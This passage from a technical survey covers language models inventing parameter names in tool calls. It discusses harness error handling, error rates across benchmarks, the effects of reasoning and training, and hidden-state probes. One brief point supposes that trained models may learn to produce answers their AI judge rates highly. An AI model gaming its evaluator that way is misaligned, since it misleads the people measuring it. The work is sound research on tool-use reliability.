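The version that worked best overall kept the failed call in the conversation and added the note in a new user turn, with a sentence describing the kind of action to take. In histories taken from real coding sessions, this raised the share of correct next actions from about 21% to 56% for one model and about 23% to 58% for another. Part of that gain comes from the model following a hint. The harness also has to choose the right hint, which is easier for an undeclared name than for many other failures.

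Very small models may respond to an error by repeating the faulty call. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using faulty calls that included some with renamed arguments. The probability of the faulty call, relative to three other possible calls, rose on average from 0.06 to 0.54 after the conversation recorded its failure.

Most of this increase came from having the text of the call in the conversation, regardless of the content of the result. A longer error message with a hint made no measurable difference. Quoting the faulty call a second time in the error message roughly doubled the probability that the model would repeat it. This is evidence against Pi's practice of copying the arguments into the message. However, larger models copied less in these tests, and Pi's users mostly run models far larger than any tested.

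Deleting the failed call doesn't solve the problem either. In free-running tests with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80% when the harness deleted failed steps. Deletion returned the model to the context that had produced the error, and because it always chose the most likely token, it wrote the same call again. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure lowered the rate to 16%, but the model did not complete more tasks, and with only 24 tasks the lower rate could be due to chance.

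Some evidence suggests that larger models recover from errors reasonably well. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop programs, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. Recovering from one error also seemed to help with later errors of the same type. These agents mostly clicked and typed, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often models recover from errors in tool calls.

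In a Hacker News discussion of Ronacher's article, a developer wrote that Claude always got the syntax of some custom tools wrong until the error message explained the correct call. Claude then succeeded on the next attempt, after a delay of one or two seconds, and made no further mistakes until the next session. This anecdote fits the view that rejecting a bad call causes little delay, but it also means that the model has to be corrected again in each session.

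Correcting the form of a call does not guarantee that the task succeeds. In a pilot reported in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), formal schemas reduced misuse of tool interfaces, but the model completed no tasks under any condition, even with detailed error reports.

### Two objections to silent repair

If a harness silently fixes calls, its developers lose useful information. Frequent use of `query` could mean that `q` is a bad name, and a sudden increase after a model update could mean that the model's behavior has changed. Ronacher discovered the problem with newer Claude models because Pi rejected the calls. A harness that dropped the invented keys would have hidden the problem and, if his hypothesis about training is right, may have helped cause it.

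Developers can easily answer this objection by keeping a log. Docker's agent records the tool and the type of repair whenever a repair succeeds, so its developers can count repairs for each tool and model. The log also has to cover dropped keys, but a parser that ignores such keys by default won't record them.

The second objection comes from a Hacker News commenter who suggested deleting the invented argument from the recorded call so that the model gets a clean history. The commenter warned that a model that had a reason to include the argument may treat its absence as an accidental omission, send the call again and get stuck in a loop.

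Leaving the argument in the history has a different drawback. The history then contains a call with an invented name followed by a successful result, and nothing in it steers the model away from using the name again. In Gumaan's experiments, recording a faulty call as a success also made the small models far more likely to repeat it.

### Repairing the call and telling the model

Another commenter in the discussion proposed a compromise in which the harness repairs the call if the intent is clear, runs it, and puts a short correction before the result. For the call with `query`, the correction could be "This tool has no `query` parameter, so the harness sent the value as `q`." For the call with `limit`, it could be "This tool cannot limit the number of suggestions." The model gets its result without an extra turn, along with an explanation of what happened to its argument. The same text can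 go into the log.

Repairing the call and attaching a correction answers both objections in theory, but the evidence for it is indirect. Woo and colleagues surveyed the error handlers in agent frameworks in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of any of them. Their results concern failed calls, so they do not show whether a model would respond to a correction attached to a successful one. A test could repair the same faulty calls with and without the correction and count how often the model used the invented parameter name again.

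The compromise would not help in the deletion example, because the correction would arrive after the files were gone. A tool that can do lasting damage needs a harness that rejects undeclared parameter names before the tool runs.

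## How often it happens and whether better reasoning prevents it

Published rates of schema hallucination range from zero in thousands of calls to about half of one model's calls in the hardest part of a test designed to provoke the error. The tests differ more than the models do. Some researchers count errors per call and others per session, many include errors unrelated to parameter names, and only some use schemas that differ from what the model tends to produce.

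### Short requests with clean schemas

Yeats and colleagues made the widest comparison. They gave 18 open models 750 requests each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark for tool calls. Each request stands alone and comes with short, well-defined schemas. The percentages in their paper work out to these counts per 750 requests:

| Model | Invented tool or parameter name | Missing parameter | Syntax error |
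|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-1b | 47 | 165 | 391 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 3 | 76 |
| Falcon3-7B | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| granite-3.1-8b | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| granite-3.2-8b | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Ministral-8B | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Hermes-2-Pro | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Hermes-3 | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| CoALM-8B | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| xLAM-2-8b | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 8 | 2 | 53 |
| granite-20b-code | 3 | 4 | 238 |
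| CoALM-70B | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| watt-tool-70B | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The median model invented a name in 3 of its 750 responses, or 0.4%. Syntax errors vary far more between models. The model granite-20b-code wrote 238 responses that a parser could not read and only 3 with an invented name. Llama-3.1-8B had similar accuracy (53%, against 58% for granite-20b-code), but its main problem was wrong types, with 278 errors. Readers can therefore infer very little about invented names from a leaderboard accuracy score.

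The column of invented names is also an imprecise count of invented parameter names. It is too high because it includes invented tools. It may be too low because each response gets only one label, so a call with `query` in place of a required `q` might be counted under missing parameters. The possible undercount hardly matters for the best models. Even if every missing parameter were really a substituted name, Llama-3.3-70B would have 3 errors and Qwen3-8B would have 4.

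Most of these counts are too small to rank the models. Three errors in 750, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.2%. Yeats and colleagues also ran five of the 8-billion-parameter models on 35,781 requests from another dataset, Glaive, which gives much more precise estimates. Four invented a tool or parameter name in 0.41–0.91% of responses, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 2.10%.

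Few benchmarks score parameter names separately. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, describes one that does, ToolScan, which includes incorrect argument names as one of its seven error types. *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios from tool specifications, also scores names separately. Among its records with faulty arguments, 223 failed mainly because of inaccurate values and only 11 mainly because of names. *HammerBench* (2024), a benchmark of phone assistants, found names to be a bigger part of the problem. When a model got all the parameter names right, the whole call was usually right too. The values in a phone request may be easier to fill in than the ambiguous optional parameters that caused trouble in *Agent Seer*.

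### Ten times the rate for the same model

Qi and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on BFCL tasks and found an invented parameter name in 8.3% of its calls to the right tool. That is about ten times the 0.8% in the table above, even though the 0.8% also counts invented tools.

Part of the gap may come from how errors are counted. Qi and colleagues count every such call that contains an invented name, whatever else is wrong with it, whereas some of the 278 responses that Yeats and colleagues labelled as type errors might also contain an invented name. The denominators differ too, but this explains little of the gap, since 8.3% becomes 6.8% as a share of all requests. Different tasks and prompt formats could account for the rest.

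The schema has a larger effect than the choice of model. The table shows how often models invented a parameter name when Qi and colleagues gave them schemas that matched their expectations or clashed with them. The rates are averaged over requests where those expectations were weak and requests where they were strong.

| Model | Schema matches | Schema clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 13.2% |
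| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 21.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.9% | 22.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 30.9% |

The rate of invented parameter names was five to eight times as high when the schema's names clashed with the ones the model expected. In the 20% of requests where Mistral-7B's expectations were strongest, it invented a name about half the time. This also helps explain why Xiong and colleagues found a rate of 0–3.67% after damaging tool definitions in many ways, since they did not change the parameter names.

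Other tests designed to provoke errors provide less evidence about invented names. Le Jeune and colleagues removed information from users' requests and checked for extraneous arguments, but they combined all the checks into a single accuracy score. *HammerBench* also tested incomplete requests and found that they led to many more hallucinated parameters. Its overall rate of hallucinated parameters rose and fell with the rate of hallucinated names, so incomplete requests may encourage invented names as well as invented values.

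Some papers count runs instead of calls, which makes the error look more common. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), GPT-4o-mini made at least one call that broke the schema in 79 of 175 runs (45%). The figure covers every kind of schema violation, and it comes from runs in which the researchers tried to insert a wrong argument into the first call. Converting it to a rate per call would require knowing how many calls each run contained.

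The rate also depends on the software that serves the model. According to the vLLM post *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Moonshot AI's own service handled thousands of tool calls by its Kimi K2 model without a single schema validation error. The post describes the debugging needed to reproduce that performance with the same model on vLLM. A perfect record might also come from constrained decoding, and it would then not show whether the model would have followed the schema without the constraint.

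### Long coding sessions

In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks, using 4,398 recorded sessions of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix bugs in Python projects. They classed 9,595 of the 120,801 tool calls as hallucinated. Their definition covers any call based on a false assumption about its environment, so most of these errors have nothing to do with schemas. About 43% involved wrong files or folders, and 42% involved missing Python modules or names.

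Violations of a tool's schema made up 1,220 (12.7%) of the hallucinated calls, or about 1% of all calls in the sessions. The category covers the number, type and format of arguments, and some of SWE-agent's commands don't have parameter names. In one example, the agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200. The tool accepts only a search term and a file, so it treated `100` as the file name. The call used an option that the tool lacks, which is much the same mistake as adding a parameter.

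All 1,220 schema errors were concentrated in 101 sessions, 2.3% of the total, with an average of twelve errors in each. If every call had independently carried the same 1% risk, about 24% of sessions would have contained at least one error, given their average length of 27 calls.

Nearly all of these errors (1,206) came from sessions in which the agent failed its task. Failed sessions were longer and more numerous in the sample, but schema errors also made up a larger share of their calls, 1.1% compared with 0.1% in successful sessions. It isn't clear whether the errors cause the failures, since an agent that is already stuck may start to write stranger calls.

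Shan and colleagues also found that when an agent recovered from a hallucinated call, it took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens to get a working version. In 30.3% of cases, the agent never retried the intended action. These figures do not include schema errors. The researchers left out every error in which the harness rejected an editor command, because agents rarely ran the same command again afterwards. An invented parameter may take less work to fix, since a harness can report it immediately, but there is no comparable measurement.

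### From one bad call to a failed task

Even a low error rate per call can limit an agent whose reasoning is sound. The edits in the Pi case were correct, and Pi still couldn't apply them. If each call fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ calls is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each call independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 50 calls is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If each failed call is retried once and the retry is also independent, the chance that both fail is $0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$, and the chance of an unrecovered failure in the 50 calls drops to about 2%.

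That result depends on the retry having the same 2% failure rate as any other call. Suppose instead that a retry fails with probability $r$ once the first attempt has failed. The chance of an unrecovered failure becomes $1 - (1 - pr)^n$, which gives these values for the same 50 calls:

| Chance that the retry also fails | Chance of an unrecovered failure |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 2% |
| 5% | 5% |
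| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 64% |

A retry is likely to be riskier than a fresh call because the same model writes it in almost the same context, so whatever led it to invent the name is still present. The context now also contains the failed call, and Gumaan found that very small models tend to copy it. Larger models sometimes repeat calls too. *Taxi* (2026), a study of agents that look for security flaws in code, estimated how often the agents repeated a call unchanged after it had failed or already been answered. The rate was 2.6 per 1,000 steps for Claude and between 10.5 and 11.4 for two Gemini generations and DeepSeek.

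A good error message helps the model correct its call by giving it information it didn't use the first time. When Shan and colleagues warned agents about the exact mismatch before running a call, the agents corrected at least 95% of the hallucinated calls. That would put them near the 5% row of the table, although most of those errors involved files and imports.

The calls are not independent either, as the SWE-agent sessions show. When errors cluster, fewer than 64% of sessions have failures, but the affected sessions have more of them. In a session like the one Ronacher replayed, where 20% of edit calls failed, the chance of an unrecovered failure in 50 calls would be 87% even if each failed call got one fully independent retry.

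An unrecovered call doesn't always ruin the task, since the agent may complete it another way. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) measured how wrong parameter names affected agents' task completion. The success rate fell by 15.4 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Agents usually recovered from choosing the wrong tool, but after a parameter error they tended to continue as if the faulty response were correct.

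Errors that pass validation may be the hardest to recover from, because nothing alerts the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested this by inserting a wrong but valid argument into the first call of a run. This turned 286 correct results into wrong ones, and in 157 of those runs the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. An agent similarly gets no warning when a server silently ignores an invented name.

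### Does reasoning help?

*The Reasoning Trap* found that training a model to reason made tool hallucination much worse. However, the study tested what models do when no suitable tool exists and did not measure invented parameters.

The researchers wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tools. In one condition the model had no tools, and the user asked for one by name. In the other it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that it couldn't help. A language model acting as judge counted a response as hallucinated if the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

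They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on tool-using tasks, both with and without a written reasoning step before each call.

| Training | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| With reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Hallucination also rose when the researchers trained the model only on mathematics problems, so practice with tools can't be the whole explanation. They conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. However, in the table's comparison, the model that reasoned also learned much more from its training, so some of the difference might come from how much the training changed the model rather than from the reasoning.

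The Qwen3 models allow a better comparison because the same model can run with thinking on or off. Thinking increased hallucination in every case, but usually by much less. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of four responses. With an irrelevant tool, its rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, and the larger Qwen3-32B's rose from 46.6% to 50.7%.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to parameter names. A model that lacks a tool has to recognise that it should stop, whereas a model that writes `query` for `q` only has to copy the right name from its prompt. The reasoning-trained model also improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which would be surprising if it had started to invent parameters often. But it still failed most of the tasks, and those failures could include many kinds of error.

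In the Pi case, the model invented keys half as often when its earlier thinking was removed from the context. This is a more direct hint that reasoning contributes to the problem, but removing the thinking also shortened the context, so the reasoning itself may not have been responsible.

### Training a model to hold back

*The Reasoning Trap* also tested two ways to reduce tool hallucination. Instructing the model not to use unlisted tools barely helped, lowering the hallucination rate when no tool was available from 90.2% to 87.5%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, lowered the rate to 55.8%. However, it also reduced the model's reward on ordinary tasks, where the right tools were available, from 0.45 to 0.34.

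Xu and colleagues had more success with a method called Relign, which lets the model ask for different tools or ask the user a question when it can't make a proper call. They first trained models on 10,000 examples, of which 3,000 had the wrong tools and another 3,000 lacked a needed value. They then used DPO to teach the models to prefer a correct call over either request, and either request over a hallucinated call.

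Across 958 test tasks, the hallucination rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 50.8% to 14.6%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 49.2% to 17.6%. Llama's ordinary pass rate also rose from 82.6% to 87.7%, and it made fewer calls per task. The results may differ from those of *The Reasoning Trap* partly because asking the user is more productive than declining. The test also favours caution, since 610 of the tasks lacked either a suitable tool or a needed value, but Xu and colleagues report improvements on the solvable tasks as well. GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

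Relign seems to do very little to reduce invented parameter names. Xu and colleagues designed the training to reduce unsuitable tool choices and made-up values, because those errors were more common. When Qi and colleagues retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of invented names fell only from 8.3% to 7.8% on BFCL, and by at most one percentage point on three other benchmarks. Relign also made the model less adaptable. The model chose the wrong tool less often with the original tools (14.6% instead of 22.7%) but more often when the right tool had an unfamiliar name (55.2% instead of 50.4%).

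One would expect this if the two problems are different. Relign teaches a model when not to call a tool, but a model that adds `requireUnique` to an otherwise correct edit was right to make the call. EscapeGuard, which strengthens attention to the schema, cut invented names by more than half in the same model.

### Are newer models better or worse?

Newer models are probably better at tool calls overall, but it is uncertain whether they invent fewer parameters. Qi and colleagues tested four recent models with thinking turned off. On tasks with renamed parameters, GPT-6.1 Sol made an error in 20.2% of cases and Kimi K3 in 22.6%, compared with 46.1% for the much older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Current models can therefore still have trouble with an unfamiliar interface, but these figures combine wrong tools, names and values, so we can't tell how many of the errors involved names.

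Larger models also did better in the experiment with clashing schemas. The larger Llama and Qwen models invented names less often than the smaller ones from the same families, but still did so in 13–15% of cases.

The best evidence in the other direction is Ronacher's finding that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 added keys to Pi's edits while older Claude models did not. *Taxi* also reports a newer model doing worse, with Gemini 3 making 19.3 tool-argument errors per 1,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 making 7.0. Most of those errors were things like nonexistent paths and missing line ranges, so they are weak evidence about invented names, but they illustrate how a new version of a model can get worse at one part of tool use while improving at others.

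To settle the question, someone would have to run successive models from the same company on the same tools and count invented names separately. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a similar public test, which Moonshot uses to compare the companies that serve its models, partly by how often their tool calls match the JSON Schema. A version for comparing models would need closed schemas, strict mode turned off, and a record of each call before the harness repairs it. It should also distinguish added parameters from substituted names, because a model could improve on one and get worse on the other.

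To tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8%, the test would need about 6,000 independent calls per model, eight times as many as Yeats and colleagues used. Short requests alone would miss errors like those in Pi, so the test should include many different recorded sessions, with both familiar and renamed parameters. Running each model with thinking on and off would also show whether reasoning affects the names it writes.

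## What a model's hidden states show about a wrong call

Error counts measure how often models invent parameter names, but not what happens inside them when they do. Describing the error as a gap between the model's representation of a tool and the tool's actual interface could mean at least three things.

Suppose a model sends `query` to `get_autocomplete`, whose parameter is `q`. On the inattention reading, the schema has little influence at that point, so the model writes a likely name instead. On the habit reading, the model takes in `q`, but its tendency to write `query` is stronger. On the mismatch reading, the model's internal state also encodes that `query` does not belong to this tool, but the model writes it anyway.

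If the model does register the mismatch, software could read that signal and stop the call. The three readings make different predictions:

| Reading | Just before the name | If the model cannot attend to the schema | Just after the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | No trace of `q` | `query` stays about as likely | No sign of a mismatch |
| Habit | `q` is present but weaker than `query` | `query` becomes more likely | No sign of a mismatch |
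| Mismatch | `q` is present, and the state marks `query` as wrong | `query` becomes more likely | A sign of the mismatch, which disappears if the schema lists `query` |

A model cannot delete a token it has written, so it might write `query` out of habit, and its hidden states might encode that the name is wrong only afterwards. A signal after the name is therefore much weaker evidence for the mismatch reading than a signal before it.

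### Probes and how to score them

For every token, each layer of a model computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that holds the information the layer passes on about the text so far. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts some property, such as whether a tool call is wrong.

To build one, researchers collect many calls, label each as right or wrong, and save the hidden state at a chosen token, often the last one in the call. They then fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability:

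$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model itself does not change.

Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong call a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a probe gives two wrong calls scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct calls scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong call scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct call, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

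### Probes on finished calls

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of hallucinated calls for each of three models, using calls to calculators and similar tools. Each detector was a small neural network that took as input the model's last-layer hidden states at the function name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. A call counted as hallucinated if its function or arguments differed from a reference answer.

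The detectors were right 72.7–86.4% of the time. Accuracy is a poor measure here, however, because most of the calls were correct. The paper's class counts show how well a detector would do by calling everything correct:

| Model | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "correct" | Wrong calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 61% |
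| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 62% |

For Qwen-7B, always answering "correct" would have been more accurate than the detector. The results for the other two models may be too favourable, because the paper describes testing on only a fifth of the 2,411 calls, but the counts add up to all of them. A simpler method, which sampled each call three times and checked whether the answers agreed, was 93.5–95% accurate. The detector needs less computation than this method because it reuses the computation that produced the call.

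Yeats and colleagues ran a broader study on the calls from their 18-model comparison. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each call in every fifth layer, and trained a separate probe for each of those layers on 70% of the calls. They left out four models for making too many errors.

Probes on most of the remaining models had an AUROC above 0.80 in most layers. They worked best in the middle to late layers, which suggests that the last layer, which Healy and colleagues used, was not the best choice. Probes on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with about 8 billion parameters.

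For comparison, Yeats and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how improbable a call is under the model that wrote it. Its mean AUROC was 0.62 for the models of about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for the largest ones. The hidden states therefore seem to contain more information about errors than the model's average confidence does. But perplexity averages over every token in the call, so one improbable name can have little effect on the score when most of the other tokens are near-certain brackets and quotation marks. A fairer baseline for invented names would be the probability of the name alone.

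Yeats and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect kinds of error they hadn't been trained on. They trained probes on wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors, and tested them on invented names, wrong types and unnecessary calls. They then swapped the two groups. For many models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.75 in both directions, and the results were better for larger models. Yeats and colleagues conclude that the probes pick up a general feature of incorrect calls.

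These probes are still crude error detectors. A threshold that catches 90% of the errors also flags about 34% of correct calls from the 70-billion-parameter models and 50–60% from the smaller ones. The probes are more useful for detecting wrong values than invented names, because validation against a closed schema catches invented names without false alarms.

### Other ways to get a high score

A probe can do well without detecting a conflict between a call and its schema. It might, for example, detect the programming language instead. In the benchmark that Yeats and colleagues used, 600 requests involve Python tools and 150 involve Java or JavaScript tools. Models make far more mistakes with the Java and JavaScript tools. Qwen3-8B made 59 of its 84 errors on those requests.

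A detector could exploit this by giving every Java and JavaScript request a high score and every Python request a low one, without looking at the call. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.78 for Qwen3-8B and 0.77 for Llama-3.3-70B, close to many of the reported scores. A hidden state almost certainly reveals which language the call is in. The shortcut could also help a probe transfer between error types if both types are more common in Java and JavaScript.

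Programming language cannot explain all of the probes' success, because Yeats and colleagues also got an AUROC of 0.92–0.98 with probes trained on the much larger Glaive dataset, which they had converted to a single Python format. When they trained probes for wrong values on one dataset and tested them on the other, the AUROC peaked at about 0.70–0.75, in the middle layers. This lower figure is probably the better estimate of how much the probes learned about errors in general, though it covers only wrong values.

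Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, found a similar problem in their results. They used hidden states to predict which calls would name the wrong tool, with an AUROC of 0.74–0.79. But nearly all the errors involved tool lists where at least two tools had example requests in the data. Checking only whether a list met that condition, without any model, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72–0.75. Within those lists, hidden states predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.51–0.63.

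A weak detector can also have an impressive headline figure. In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël (2026) looked for irregular patterns in a model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. One measure caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls from Llama 3.1 8B, or 98.2%. But its precision was only 23.6%, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, and its AUROC was 0.541. Combining several measures worked much better, with an AUROC of up to 0.900 for Mistral 7B.

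### Too few invented names to tell

Even a probe that detects most errors might miss invented names. The median of the 14 models in Yeats and colleagues' main probe analysis invented a tool or parameter name only twice in 750 responses. With 30% of the responses set aside for testing, a typical test set would contain at most one such error.

The transfer experiment has the same weakness. For Qwen3-8B, the group of errors that includes invented names has 31 wrong types, 7 unnecessary calls and 3 invented names. A probe that had an AUROC of 0.80 on the other errors but did no better than chance on the invented names would still score 0.78 overall, because the AUROC is an average over all the wrong calls.

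The Glaive data could settle this. The error rates imply that each of the five models tested on it invented about 150 to 750 tool or parameter names. That is enough to score these errors separately, but Yeats and colleagues give separate results only for wrong values.

### Reading the state before a value

A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of a call can use everything in the call, including the mistake. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this by reading the hidden state just before the model writes each parameter's value. Their probe predicted whether the value would be correct with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the model's own token probabilities. The probe worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

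They used the probe to choose training data, for cases where a developer has many user requests but few expert-checked answers:

1. They fine-tune a model on the small set of checked answers.
2. They train a probe on that model, using the same checked answers.
3. The model writes seven candidate calls for each unchecked request.
4. The probe scores every parameter in each candidate, and the average becomes the candidate's score. The best candidate joins the training data if its score passes a threshold, usually 0.9 or 0.95.
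5. They fine-tune the original model again on the enlarged set.

Yu and colleagues tested this on five open models and seven benchmarks, with the right tool already chosen. The table shows how often the arguments matched the reference answer exactly, averaged over models and benchmarks.

| Training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7% |
| Checked answers only | 51.6% |
| Adding all of the model's own answers | 53.9% |
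| Adding answers chosen by token probability | 44.2% |
| Adding answers chosen by majority vote | 48.9% |
| Adding answers chosen by the probe | 59.6% |

Most of the improvement from 19.7% came from ordinary fine-tuning, partly because the untrained models often failed to write a well-formed answer. The probe added another 8 points, and it did better than the checked answers alone in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark. On two of the benchmarks, using the probe again to choose among several finished calls added a further 4.6 points on average.

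These results show that the signal is useful, but they don't favour the mismatch reading. The probe uses the hidden state from before the model generates the value, so two attempts that are identical up to that point get the same score, even if only one then produces a correct value. The score therefore measures how likely the model is to get this parameter right, not whether a particular value is wrong.

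The probe also comes too late for invented names, because the model has already written the name when it reaches the value. Yu and colleagues concentrated on values because those cause most failures. In their audit of seven frontier models, only 2.1% of failed calls broke the schema. (If some of those schemas allowed additional properties, the audit would have missed invented names there.)

One part of the paper's method could still help with parameters the model adds. When the software chooses among finished calls, it can keep the model's values but drop a field if its probe score is low or if few of the other candidates include it. That might remove a stray `requireUnique`, although the paper doesn't report how often the dropped fields were undeclared.

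The probe is also specific to its setting. When Yu and colleagues tried it on a different dataset, its AUROC fell to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B. If these models had a general internal signal for wrong parameters, the probe would probably transfer better.

### Changing what the model attends to

Probes show only that a signal exists, and the model may not use it. To find out what influences a call, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the call changes.

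In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) measured how much attention three models gave each tool's definition in 198 cases where they chose the wrong tool. The right tool's definition received the most attention in 80% of these cases, compared with 21% expected by chance. This is evidence against inattention as the cause of the wrong choices.

Chen then artificially increased the models' attention to the right definition, which corrected 91% of the wrong choices. Moving that definition to the front of the list corrected only 18%, and repeating it corrected 17%. So more attention can fix an error even when a lack of attention did not cause it.

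Qi and colleagues reduced invented names with EscapeGuard, a method that strengthens attention to the schema. Its success fits the inattention reading, but it fits the habit reading equally well, since extra attention might help the schema outweigh the habit.

In Chen's experiments, the boost didn't improve the arguments. At the best setting for whole calls, it repaired 13% of the faulty calls and broke 13% of the correct ones. Chen's test counted wrong names and wrong values together. Whether a value is wrong usually depends on the user's request, so more attention to the schema is unlikely to fix it. EscapeGuard may also break fewer correct calls, because it acts only when it detects a clash.

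Wu and colleagues came closer to testing parameter names. They wrote a tool's name into the answer and let the model write the arguments. With familiar parameter names, the arguments matched the schema in 70% of calls for Gemma 3 4B, 27% for Qwen 3 4B and 53% for Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced the parameter names with labels such as `p1` and `p2`, the rates fell to 10%, 0% and 30%.

Tajdini and colleagues found that neutral names reduced accuracy by only about two points, so this evidence for habit may be weaker than it looks. The results may differ because of the task. Wu and colleagues tried only 30 combinations per model, and they usually forced a tool that did not suit the request, such as a stock-price lookup for someone setting an alarm. That leaves little to connect the request with `p1`. They also examined only the finished text, so their experiment cannot show whether `p1` was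 present in the hidden state when the model wrote something else.

The mismatch reading has a parallel in how models decide whether to use a tool at all. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that models' hidden states contained information about whether they needed a tool, yet the models often acted against it. Something similar could happen with parameter names, but deciding to call a tool and copying a name are different enough that a finding about one doesn't establish the other.

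### Experiments that could separate the readings

The simplest test would be to give a model the same call, which uses `query`, under two schemas, one that lists `q` and one that lists `query`, and compare a probe's scores at the end. If the probe responds only to features of the call, such as its language or an odd-looking name, the scores should be about equal. If it responds to the mismatch, the score should be higher when the schema lists `q`. Yeats and colleagues already fed finished calls back through the models to collect hidden states, so their method would need little change.

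A researcher could test whether the signal comes before the error by reading the hidden state at the opening quotation mark of the parameter name. They could train a probe to recover the schema's name for the parameter from that state, then test it on tools and names absent from its training data. If the probe recovers `q` when the model goes on to write `query`, inattention is an unlikely explanation. For an added parameter like those in Pi, the researcher would read the state just after the last legal value.

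Blocking attention to the schema would test whether it has any influence at that point. *When Not to Imitate* (2026) applied this technique to tool choice by blocking attention to the part of the prompt that marks when a remembered skill doesn't apply. Qwen3-8B's preference for the wrong tool rose by 3.45, measured in raw token scores, while in a similar test Qwen3-14B's rose by only 0.27. A version for parameter names would block attention to the schema and measure the probability of `query`. It should also block the schema from the start of the call, because earlier tokens may already have passed on its information.

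If a probe found a sign of mismatch before the model wrote the name, researchers would still need to test whether the model can use it. Wu and colleagues showed how to do this for tool choice. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states for requests that need it. They then added the difference between two tools' averages to the hidden state for a new request. In eight models, this switched the call to the chosen tool in 56–78% of cases. A researcher could strengthen a mismatch signal in the same way and count how often the model then writes the correct name.

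All of these experiments need access to the model's internal states. Researchers can run them on open models, but only Anthropic could run them on the Claude models that failed in Pi.

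## Security when a server accepts undeclared parameters

The effect of an invented parameter name depends on how the server handles it. Most of the invented names described so far led to rejected calls, lost turns or misleading results. An invented name becomes a security problem when it happens to match a parameter that the server accepts but the schema doesn't list, and that parameter does something nobody authorised.

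As before, let $D$ be the names that the schema declares and $C$ the names in the call. Let $A$ be the names that the server acts on. Any name in $C$ but not in $D$ is a schema hallucination, but it has an effect only if

$$C \cap (A \setminus D) \neq \varnothing,$$

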